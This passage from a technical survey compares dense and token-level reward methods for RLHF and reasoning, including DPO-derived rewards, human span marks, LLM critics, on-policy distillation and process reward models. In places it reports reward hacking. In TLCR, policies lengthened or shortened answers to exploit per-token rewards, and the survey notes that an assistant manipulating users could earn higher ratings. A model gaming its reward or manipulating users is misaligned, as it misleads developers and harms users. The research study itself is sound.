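| Summaries, Llama 3 8B | −0.10 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.99 |

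ABC scored below sparse PPO in all four rows, the reverse of Chan and colleagues' finding. GPT-4's judgments support RED less strongly than the reward scores do. For LLaMA on questions, RED raised the share of wins against the starting model from 33.5% to 59.5% and cut losses from 31.5% to 20.5%. For Llama 3, wins rose from 38.0% to 44.5%, but losses rose from 25.5% to 31.5%, so the gap between wins and losses barely changed.

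With LLaMA, RED also raised RLOO's score on questions from −0.08 to 0.25. This is puzzling because RED subtracts the same prompt score from every response in the group, which leaves a whole-response RLOO update unchanged. The gain must have come from something else, such as a token-level version of RLOO or ordinary variation between runs.

Li and colleagues also trained models on half the difference between a helpfulness score and a harm score. This combined score, calculated from their test results, rose with RED in one of three set-ups and fell in the other two. In the RLOO set-up, helpfulness rose from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%.

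In *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Zhang (2025) criticises methods that score partial responses because reward models never see such text in training. Zhang presents SCAR as a solution because it assigns credit within a finished response. But SCAR must score versions of that response with pieces replaced by blank space, which are just as unfamiliar to the reward model. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SCAR assumes the reward model can score incomplete text meaningfully. SCAR also can't work with a rule that checks only the final answer.

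SCAR's other difficulty is that an exact calculation for $N$ pieces needs $2^N$ scores, or about a million for 20 pieces. Cao and colleagues group the words into grammatical phrases or whole sentences and use an approximation called Owen values, which treats distant groups as single blocks. The number of scores then grows with $N^2$. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on summarization, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with single tokens as pieces and 7 with phrases, and the rewards were similar. With phrases, SCAR also reached a higher reward than the other methods for the same GPU time.

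Language-model judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those from sparse training in 61.2% of comparisons and to ABC's in 60.3%. For responses to instructions, they preferred SCAR's to those from sparse training in 56.3% of comparisons and to ABC's in 54.9%.

### Token rewards from a DPO-trained model

DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs, but the resulting model also implies a reward for each token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derived this in *From r to* $Q^*$ (2024), and Zhong, Shan and colleagues reached it independently in *DPO Meets PPO* (2024).

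Start with the usual RLHF goal of maximising reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $V^*$ its expected return, including the penalties. At each token, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability by a factor that depends on how good the choice is:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

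Here $r_t$ is the reward without the KL penalty. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the original reward with potential-based shaping, where the potential is $V^*$. Its sum over the response is the final score minus $V^*(s_1)$. Two responses to the same prompt share the term $V^*(s_1)$, so it cancels when we compare them. The Bradley-Terry probability then depends only on the two sums of log-ratios, and DPO fits those sums to preference data. A DPO-trained model therefore approximates $\pi^*$, and the developer can compute a reward for each token from the model's probabilities. Implicit process rewards for mathematical reasoning are based on the same derivation.

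If the values in the four-sentence example belong to the best policy and $\beta = 0.1$, an ideal DPO model makes the first and third sentences 2.7 times as probable as the reference model does, cuts the second, false sentence to about 2% of its former probability and leaves the fourth unchanged. The four sentences then get rewards of +0.1, −0.4, +0.1 and 0. Preferences between whole responses can determine this split only if the model has the right total reward for every possible response. The split is then fixed because the next-token probabilities must add up to 1. With limited data, it depends on how well the model generalises.

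RTO uses these log-ratios as rewards in PPO and adds the reward model's score at the last token:

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r_\phi(x,y)$$

Without the reward model's score at the end, and with $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the optimal policy would be the DPO model.

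Zhong and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and compared several ways of placing the same rewards. The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard (adjusted for style).

| Placement of the DPO rewards | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All at the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| At the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| At each token (RTO) | 27.0 | 20.3 |
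| At each token, with their total subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The first three rows have the same total reward for any given response, so the differences between them come from where in the response the reward is placed. In the last row, the DPO rewards cancel out, and the total is the reward model's score. That version is exact potential-based shaping, and it did about as well as RTO. The DPO model therefore helped mainly by delivering credit earlier, and its score for the whole response added little.

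Ordinary PPO scored 19.5 and 16.2, but its reward model had 8 billion parameters and RTO's had 1 billion, so the two methods differed in more than where the reward was placed. RTO also matched PPO with about an eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO levelled off.

Zhong and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this efficiency. As in the result of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, a learner that receives only whole-response rewards may have to try every possible response. If it receives token rewards from a strong model that gives some response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, where $A$ is the number of options per token, then $A^{\xi+1}$ tries are enough, however long the response is. But the theorem assumes true token rewards, which would be new feedback, so it can't explain gains from redistributing an existing score.

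### Smoothing or finding the right tokens

Redistribution could help either because rewards arrive throughout the response or because they go to the tokens responsible for the score. Splitting the score evenly across tokens isolates the first effect, but the two papers that tested this disagree. Chan and colleagues report averages during training, while Cao and colleagues report test scores after training, so results should only be compared within a row.

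| Task and paper | Sparse reward | Even split | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Chan and colleagues | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Reviews, Cao and colleagues | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries, Chan and colleagues | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Summaries, Cao and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue, Chan and colleagues | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Dialogue, Cao and colleagues | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

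In one paper, the even split hurt on reviews and helped in dialogue. In the other it did the opposite, even though Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' code for both tasks. Each paper's own method came first in every row, which often happens when researchers put the most work into their own method. These results don't support a general claim that spreading a score evenly improves the final model, although the length experiment suggests it can prevent some runs from collapsing.

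A test by Li and colleagues suggests that the shares don't have to be accurate. They added random noise to RED's token rewards, as large as the normal variation of those rewards within a response, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. RED still beat sparse PPO. But about half the variation still came from RED's original rewards, so the test shows that RED can work with inaccurate token rewards, not that the location of the rewards is irrelevant.

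Nikulkov tested directly whether ABC finds the right places, using ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which a model has to find the earliest wrong step or recognise that there isn't one. ABC averaged 24.7 out of 100 on the benchmark's F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. The attention weights came from a TCRM reward model whose own scores at the ends of steps reached 44.9, so the network held information about errors that its attention weights didn't show. This is weak evidence about chat, where a movie review's sentiment may depend on a few obvious words, but it is a reason not to use attention to assign credit in reasoning.

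The strongest evidence that the location of rewards matters comes from RTO, where moving the same rewards from the last token to individual tokens raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 5.9 points. But some of that gain could come from rewards arriving earlier. A developer can test this by adding two runs with the same reward model, one that splits the score evenly over the tokens and one that keeps the reward sparse but sets $\lambda$ to 1. If either does as well as the redistributed reward, the gain didn't come from finding the right tokens.

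## Getting feedback on parts of a response from people, critics and teacher models

Splitting up an existing score adds no information to it. To learn more from each response, a developer needs feedback on its parts. People can mark the mistakes, a language model can do the same job more cheaply, or the developer can use a stronger model's probabilities to grade every token.

### People who mark the mistakes

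Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had a model answer factual questions in a paragraph, using passages supplied with each question. Annotators then marked three types of error in the answers. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type, and each one gives its rewards at a different density:

| Error | When the reward arrives | Reward | Weight |
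|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | After each sub-sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable facts | After each sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | At the end of the response | A graded score | 0.3 |

The reward densities reflect the level of detail at which annotators could agree. Two annotators rarely marked exactly the same span, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant or a sentence was false.

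The method, called Fine-Grained RLHF, adds these rewards to the usual KL penalty and trains the policy with PPO. If reward model $k$ divides the response into $L_k$ segments and segment $j$ ends at token $T_j^k$, the reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

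The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 at the last token of a segment and 0 elsewhere, and $w_k$ is the weight from the table.

In the paper's illustration, someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model wrongly answers that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, a total of −0.2. The second gets 0.3 and 0.5, and the whole response gets another 0.3 for completeness. The return from the false sentence is still 0.9, because it includes the later rewards. PPO can penalise that sentence only if the critic has learned that a true opening with the same continuation would return more, in this case 1.9.

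Annotators took about 6 minutes per question to mark and correct the errors in one response, and about the same time to compare all six pairs among four responses. Writing an answer from scratch took 15 minutes.

### What the marks were worth

Wu and colleagues first tested the effect of denser rewards alone, on a task with one type of error. GPT-2 large continued pieces of web text for up to 48 tokens, and the Perspective classifier scored the toxicity. The dense version rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity score. These rewards add up to the whole-response reward plus a constant, so this is potential-based shaping and involves no new human judgement. The table shows the highest toxicity among four continuations, averaged over prompts, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model.

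| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole-response reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Sentence-level rewards also lowered toxicity in fewer training steps. They work well for toxicity because a classifier can recognise an insult before the response is finished, whereas an ordinary reward model is unreliable on partial text.

The question-answering test used people's marks. The policy was T5-large, a small model by later standards, and the baseline was ordinary RLHF on preferences from the same annotators. Judges compared the two models' answers to 200 questions. They found the fine-grained model's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. The fine-grained model also made fewer factual errors. On overall quality, judges preferred its answer in 30.5% of cases and the baseline's in 24.5%. That 6-point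 gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance, though the improvement in completeness is harder to explain by chance.

The test changed reward density and error categories together, so we can't tell from it which one helped. The categories are a plausible cause, since the ordinary reward model picked the preferred response only 57.2% of the time, not far above guessing, while the completeness model picked the more complete one 70.9% of the time. A policy might have improved just as much from three specific scores at the end of the response, but Wu and colleagues didn't report such a run.

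They removed one reward model at a time. The first two columns below show the share of segments that the reward models classified as error-free.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three reward models | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
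| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages, because every true sentence earned 0.5 whether or not it answered the question, and nothing offset the gain from adding more. Without the factuality reward, the model stopped using the passages and made up direct answers. Even small changes in the weights had large effects. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average length from 110 to 75 and made the answers less factual. A developer who adds rewards for parts of a response therefore has to decide how much a false sentence matters compared with a missing one. Annotators make this choice implicitly when they compare whole responses.

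### Choosing the unit

Smaller units give more rewards per response but are harder to judge. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, point out that Llama 3.1's vocabulary contains tokens such as "Brit", "cod" and "redd". Whether such a fragment was a good choice depends on the tokens that complete the word.

Their reward model scores segments of a few tokens each. Within a phrase, the next token is usually easy to predict, while the start of a new phrase is less certain. So a new segment begins wherever the entropy of the fine-tuned model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, exceeds 1.75. The data contain only preferences between whole responses. To learn from them, the reward model averages its scores over a response's $N$ segments,

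$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_\phi(s_i, a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is segment $i$ and $s_i$ the text before it. It then puts the averages for the two responses into the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Nobody tells the model which segments were good. It has to work that out from phrases that recur across many preferred or rejected responses. During PPO, each segment's score is divided evenly among its tokens.

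Yin and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy for each unit. The table shows win rates on two chat benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for length.

| Unit | AlpacaEval 2, Phi-3-mini | Arena-Hard, Phi-3-mini | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.05 | 31.3 | 21.20 | 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | – | – |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 25.11 | 30.4 |
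| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 23.84 | 26.0 |

Segment rewards came first in every column, but rewarding units smaller than the whole response didn't reliably help. Token rewards hurt Phi-3-mini on Arena-Hard and helped Llama 3. The Llama model with segment rewards also wrote longer answers on Arena-Hard than the one with whole-response rewards (616 tokens against 513), which may have influenced the judge.

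How the rewards were normalised mattered more than the choice of unit. PPO works best when rewards have a stable scale, so implementations usually subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. Yin and colleagues estimated both as functions of a segment's relative position in the response. With no normalisation, or with a single mean and standard deviation, the AlpacaEval 2 score for Phi-3-mini fell from 31.05 to about 20 or lower, well below the whole-response result. One likely reason is that the reward model learned from an average while PPO maximises a sum, and a sum favours longer responses whenever typical segments score above zero. Subtracting the typical score for each position removes much of that incentive, and the models trained without this step did write longer answers.

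Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, chose sentences as the unit. A small neural network cuts the text, because full stops also appear in decimals and code. A sentence's score is the change in the reward model's output from the end of the previous sentence to the end of this one:

$$\hat{r}_i = r_\phi(x, c_1,\dots,c_i) - r_\phi(x, c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

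If these scores had equal weights, their sum would equal the last output minus the first, and training would produce an ordinary reward model. So the model also learns a weight $w_i$ for each sentence and uses $\sum_i w_i \hat{r}_i$ as the score for the response. The weights depend on the finished response, so an early sentence's reward changes with what the policy writes later, as it does with Attention-Based Credit.

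On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the sentence model reached 80.7% accuracy. A whole-response model reached 78.0% and a token-level model 76.4%. Qiu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with each reward and compared the results on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts:

| Opponent of the sentence-level policy | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
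|---|---|---|
| Whole-response reward model | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Same sentence model, total given at the end | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Token-level reward model | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Whole-response model scoring each sentence | 76.5% | 59.5% |

After adjusting for length, the policy is almost level with the one trained on ordinary whole-response rewards. The second row compares different ways of placing the same total reward within a response, and the adjusted lead there is about two standard errors. So most of the 58.5% win rate seems to come from longer answers, with perhaps a small gain from giving rewards sentence by sentence.

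The last row shows that reusing an existing reward model can backfire. Scoring each sentence by the change in a whole-response model's output, much as RED does for tokens, gave a much worse policy. Performance also fell when Yin and colleagues used a whole-response reward model to score segments. Phi-3-mini scored 18.89 on AlpacaEval 2 before training and 14.39 after it. RED's reported gains may therefore not carry over to other set-ups.

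The two papers seem to disagree about scoring individual sentences, which did poorly for Yin and colleagues. An ablation by Qiu and colleagues suggests that how a reward model combines its scores matters as much as where it divides the text, which may explain the disagreement. A plain average of sentence scores, close to the formula that Yin and colleagues used, won only 40.1% of comparisons with Qiu and colleagues' full method, no better than the whole-response model did.

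### Larger actions with the same final reward

In *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the reward model still scores only the finished response, but PPO treats each group of tokens, usually five, as a single action, called a macro action. The critic predicts one value per group, all the tokens in a group share an advantage, and clipping applies to the group's joint probability.

Grouping tokens into single actions reduces the number of steps between a token and the final score. In groups of five, a token 200 places from the end is only 40 actions from it. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this raises the final score's weight in the token's credit from 0.00004 to 0.13.

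On Reddit summaries, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with macro actions needed 1,700 updates to reach the reward that ordinary PPO reached in 3,700. By the end of training, it scored 1.41, compared with 0.84 for ordinary PPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 2.47 and 1.90. Human judges preferred the macro-action summaries in 74% of comparisons for the smaller model and 69% for the larger one, though they saw only 50 examples. The gains were smaller in dialogue and tiny on web questions. On programming problems, where the final reward was a compiler signal, the larger model's first-attempt success rate rose from 7.0% to 9.5%.

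Chai and colleagues also varied the size of the groups. On summaries, treating the whole response as one action gave the highest reward, which is consistent with the success of REINFORCE and RLOO on the same task. However, GPT-4 rated the summaries from groups of five above those with the highest reward. In dialogue, groups of ten did best. Macro actions add no information about which words were good. They are an easy way to fix PPO when its credit fades too fast, a problem that raising $\lambda$ also addresses.

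### Language models that mark or edit spans

Human marks are expensive to collect for every new task. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as the critic instead. This critic writes comments, unlike PPO's critic, which predicts values. After each response, it receives a description of the task, three worked examples, the response and sometimes the response's final reward. It then identifies good and bad spans. Each token in a good span gets +1, and each token in a bad span gets −1. The policy's reward is a weighted sum of these marks and the final reward.

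The researchers trained GPT-2 large as the policy for positive sentiment, with GPT-3.5 as the critic. Given negative prompts, the policy produced positive continuations 59.1% of the time, compared with 43.1% for PPO with the final reward alone, and its text was slightly more fluent. In an experiment on reducing toxicity, the critic's marks worked better than the final reward even on their own. The method also learned faster when Llama 2 7B served as both policy and critic.

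Unlike potential-based shaping rewards, the marks don't cancel out, so they change what the policy is optimized for. In the sentiment task each mark had a weight of 0.2, so a ten-token phrase of praise added 2 to the total, as much as a large change in the final score. This is harmless when the goal is praise, but it would matter in a task where the spans the critic marks as good differ from what users want.

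The critic has to read every response throughout training. Cao, Shu and colleagues report that their method still beat the baseline when both had the same computing budget. A developer can avoid the running cost by collecting marks once and training a small model to predict them, as Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) did in *TLCR*:

1. GPT-4 receives a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and edits the rejected one as little as possible to make it acceptable.
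2. A program compares the two versions. Tokens that GPT-4 deleted or replaced count as negative, tokens it added count as positive, and the rest are neutral.
3. A 7-billion-parameter model learns to predict the probability $D$ that a token is positive, given the text before it. The target for neutral tokens is 0.5.
4. During PPO, each token's reward is $2D - 1$, which lies between −1 and 1.

The learned model matched GPT-4's labels 81.4% of the time. It gave a negative score to the name "Elon Musk" in an answer that called him the head of the food company Mars. In another answer, where the year 2008 was wrong, it marked only the "08" because the tokeniser had split the number.

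Llama 2 7B trained this way scored 5.04 out of 10 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, against 4.68 for PPO with a whole-response reward. Rounding the rewards to +1, 0 or −1 gave 4.89. Yoon and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on GPT-4's edited pairs, and the resulting policy scored 4.21, so the edits alone didn't produce the gain. The scores are averages over three runs, but the benchmark has only 80 questions.

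Per-token rewards led to a new kind of reward hacking. When the researchers removed the negative rewards, the policy wrote longer and longer responses, which earned more positive rewards. It wrote less when they removed the positive rewards, because shorter responses incurred fewer penalties. With both, the two effects roughly balanced, but the method doesn't guarantee this for another dataset. A whole-response score doesn't create this incentive unless the reward model favours length.

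### A stronger model that grades every token

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Usually the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the drawback: the student never practises continuing from its own mistakes, so they can compound when it writes alone. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher grades it. The advantage of each token is

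$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 0.41. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the advantage is −3.0. The average of $-A_t$ over tokens sampled from the student is the student's KL divergence from the teacher, which is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities.

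Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) notes that a developer can turn an RLHF program into this method by changing one line to replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the teacher. With a better model in place of the policy's old copy, the same formula provides all of the feedback. The teacher doesn't have to write anything and needs only one pass over the student's text, which can be unfinished.

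One of the lab's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student treats it as arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalises the tokens that begin the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the text before it. An outcome reward would have penalised all those tokens equally.

This formula scores each token separately. An exact gradient for the divergence over whole responses would also add the log-ratios of the later tokens, so a harmless-looking phrase that led the student to make mistakes later would be penalized too. Thinking Machines Lab left those terms out because including them didn't improve results, but that choice may not suit every task. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of the paper *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, reports that the token-level estimate is brittle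 over long tasks.

### What teachers achieved in 2025 and 2026

Researchers had already proposed on-policy distillation by 2023. Thinking Machines Lab took its inspiration from a 2025 result by the developers of Qwen3. The Qwen3 team started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already imitated a teacher's text, then compared two ways of continuing:

| Measure | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
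|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

The method that took fewer hours did clearly better in mathematics, although those hours exclude the time spent creating the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab ran a more controlled comparison. It trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for the original model. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and the lab estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less computation. But the student was copying a solution that reinforcement learning had already found, so the experiment shows that most of the original computation went into searching for that solution rather than changing the model's parameters.

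In its most relevant test for ordinary text, the lab trained Qwen3-8B as an assistant that had to know internal company documents. Training on a mixture of documents and chat raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. The lab then used on-policy distillation on chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, so no person or reward model had to judge the responses. This raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the knowledge score to 41%.

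Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable" because the student can score well only by writing text to which the teacher assigns high probability. This rules out the kind of nonsense that a reward model would score highly, but the student still learns the teacher's faults.

The method spread quickly. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using it or a close variant. Developers can use the teacher's signal alone or add it to a task reward, and LMSYS (2026) describes training software that supports both. In its first experiment, which used no task reward, a Qwen3.5 model learned from a teacher version of itself to reason more briefly without losing performance.

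### When to use a sparse reward and when to use a teacher

A developer with a limited set of problems with checkable answers could use them to train either the small model that users will run or a larger teacher. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. In the paper's recipe, GRPO first trains the teacher on the problems with a sparse right-or-wrong reward. The student then imitates some of the teacher's solutions as a warm-up before on-policy distillation. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

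| Training of the student | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO directly on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Full recipe | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| Teacher without GRPO | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| No warm-up | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| Warm-up only | 76.0% | 22.4% |

Sparse rewards helped the larger model more, because it solves enough problems to learn from its successes. Dense rewards worked better for passing what it learned to the student. But dense rewards from a teacher that had not been trained with GRPO worked worse than training the student directly with sparse rewards. The ranking was the same with Llama models. On MATH, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 55.4% with a 70-billion-parameter teacher that had not been trained with GRPO, 59.8% with direct GRPO, and 62.1% with the GRPO-trained teacher. On code, the gaps relative to direct GRPO were similar for trained teachers and within the margin of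 error for untrained ones.

The warm-up helps because of the logarithm in the advantage. Without it, the student often generates tokens to which the teacher gives almost no probability. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.0001, the advantage is −7.6, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. The warm-up trains the student by imitation, which moves its output closer to text that the teacher might generate.

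Sparse rewards became useful on the student again after distillation. In a version that held back half the problems, GRPO on that half raised the student's MATH score from 75.4% to 78.5%, while repeating the old problems raised it to 75.7%. Giving the held-back half to the teacher instead raised the student's score by a further 0.8 points.

These comparisons hold the number of problems fixed but not the computation, and GRPO takes more computation on a larger teacher. The teacher and student also have to share a tokeniser, and the largest student had 8 billion parameters. Sang and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Training a teacher for helpfulness or tone would require a learned reward model, and the student would then pick up any ways the teacher had learned to exploit that model's flaws.

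## Scoring the steps of a chain of reasoning

A careful reader can often identify the step where a mathematical solution goes wrong. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether the final answer is right.

Developers use PRMs either to select the best of many solutions written by a language model, which leaves the model unchanged, or to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, which changes it. Success at selection doesn't show that a PRM will work as a reward. Selection reduces the step scores to one number per solution, so it doesn't test whether the PRM credited the right steps. It also uses solutions from a fixed model, whereas a policy in training moves towards whatever the PRM overrates. Cui (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, noted that dense rewards had worked well in selection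 but that their potential in reinforcement learning was still largely unrealized.

### Cutting, labelling and scoring

Most PRMs treat each line of a solution as a step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned their model on correct solutions with one step per line, only to teach it the format. People then marked each step of its solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covers steps that are valid but misleading or unhelpful. In one problem, the solver must find the numerator, x, of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The line "5x = 6x − 14" is correct, but if the next line concluded that x = 7, it would be negative, because the answer is 14.

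Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that is wrong or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake counts as correct, and the mistake and all steps after it count as incorrect. The process reward model (PRM) learns to predict these labels.

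To rank finished solutions, a program has to combine the step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, while other researchers take the lowest. The choice matters for long solutions. A solution with twenty steps, each with a 0.98 chance of being correct, scores 0.67 when the chances are multiplied. That ranks it below a short solution with one doubtful step at 0.7 and the rest near 1. Taking the lowest score reverses that ranking.

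In reinforcement learning, the policy receives a reward at the end of each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one formula, where $z_t$ is step $t$ and $q$ is the PRM's probability that the step is correct:

$$r_t = \log q(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_{1:t})$$

These rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of the step scores. They are never positive, so extra steps tend to lower the total even when they are good. If each step scores 0.95, ten steps total −0.51 and two steps total −0.10. Using $q$ itself as the reward would instead favor extra steps, with ten totaling 9.5 and two totaling 1.9. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a method that puts most of the weight on the lowest-scoring step, because a policy can exploit a sum by adding steps with spuriously high scores.

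### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues compared step feedback with outcome feedback on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained it by expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes many solutions, a selector picks the good ones, and the model learns to imitate them. The selector was a final-answer check, an outcome reward model (ORM) or a process reward model (PRM). The PRM selected from 96 candidates for each step before the model wrote the next one.

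At test time the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. The last column below gives the share of solutions with correct final answers in which human raters found a wrong step.

| Training | Choice at test time | Wrong final answer | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
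| Final-answer check | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| ORM's choices, without imitation first | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then ORM's choices | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then PRM's choices | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many correct answers as imitating full solutions and needed far less labelling, but the model's reasoning was worse. In one problem, the task is to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. The model's answer of 12 is correct, but its explanation is that "there are 2 days in a day".

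Both the PRM and the ORM reduced reasoning errors compared with a plain answer check. The last two rows are too close to separate, since raters looked at only 200 problems per model. The table also mixes the effects of training and selection. When each model gave a single answer per problem, the error rate was 41.1% after imitation alone, 35.0% after further training with the answer check, 34.4% with the PRM and 31.2% with the ORM. The PRM was therefore slightly worse than the ORM as a training signal, although the 3.2-point gap has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The ORM also learned from much more data, with 96 solutions to every training problem, whereas people had labelled only 1,560 solutions for the PRM.

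The ORM did well partly because it had learned to judge steps. After each step, it predicted whether the final answer would be right, but its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the actual outcomes 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to good answers. An assistant that manipulates its users might well get higher satisfaction ratings, and an ORM trained on those ratings would not be trained to penalise the manipulation.

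### Selection with 800,000 human labels

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, based on GPT-4, and harder problems from the MATH dataset. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly showed annotators wrong solutions that the current PRM had rated highly, because each contained at least one mistake the PRM had missed. In a smaller simulation, a similar strategy made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

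The resulting PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. It beat the ORM and majority voting at every sample size, and its lead grew as the number of candidates rose. It also led on 234 recent science and mathematics exam questions, scoring 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

The large ORM and PRM had trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They used the large PRM in place of human annotators and trained small reward models on identical solutions with either step labels or outcome labels. The models trained on step labels performed better at every dataset size.

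All of these results concern selecting among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. Their PRM gave each finished solution a more reliable overall score, which a developer could also use as a terminal reward. The experiments don't test whether rewarding each step would improve on that terminal reward.

### Labels from rollouts

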